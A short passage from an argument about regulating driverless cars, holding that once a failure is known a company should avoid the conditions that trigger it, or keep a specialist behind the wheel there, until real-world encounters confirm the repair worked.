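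The argument from delay is also stronger for unknown flaws than for those already on video. Society may reasonably accept some risk that flaws will be discovered in use, as it does with new medicines, provided that the first fleets are small and somebody is looking for failures. Once a failure is known, the company learns little from continued driverless operation in the same conditions that it could not learn with a specialist behind the wheel. The company should then have to avoid those conditions, or show why it can't, until a count of real encounters confirms that the repair worked.
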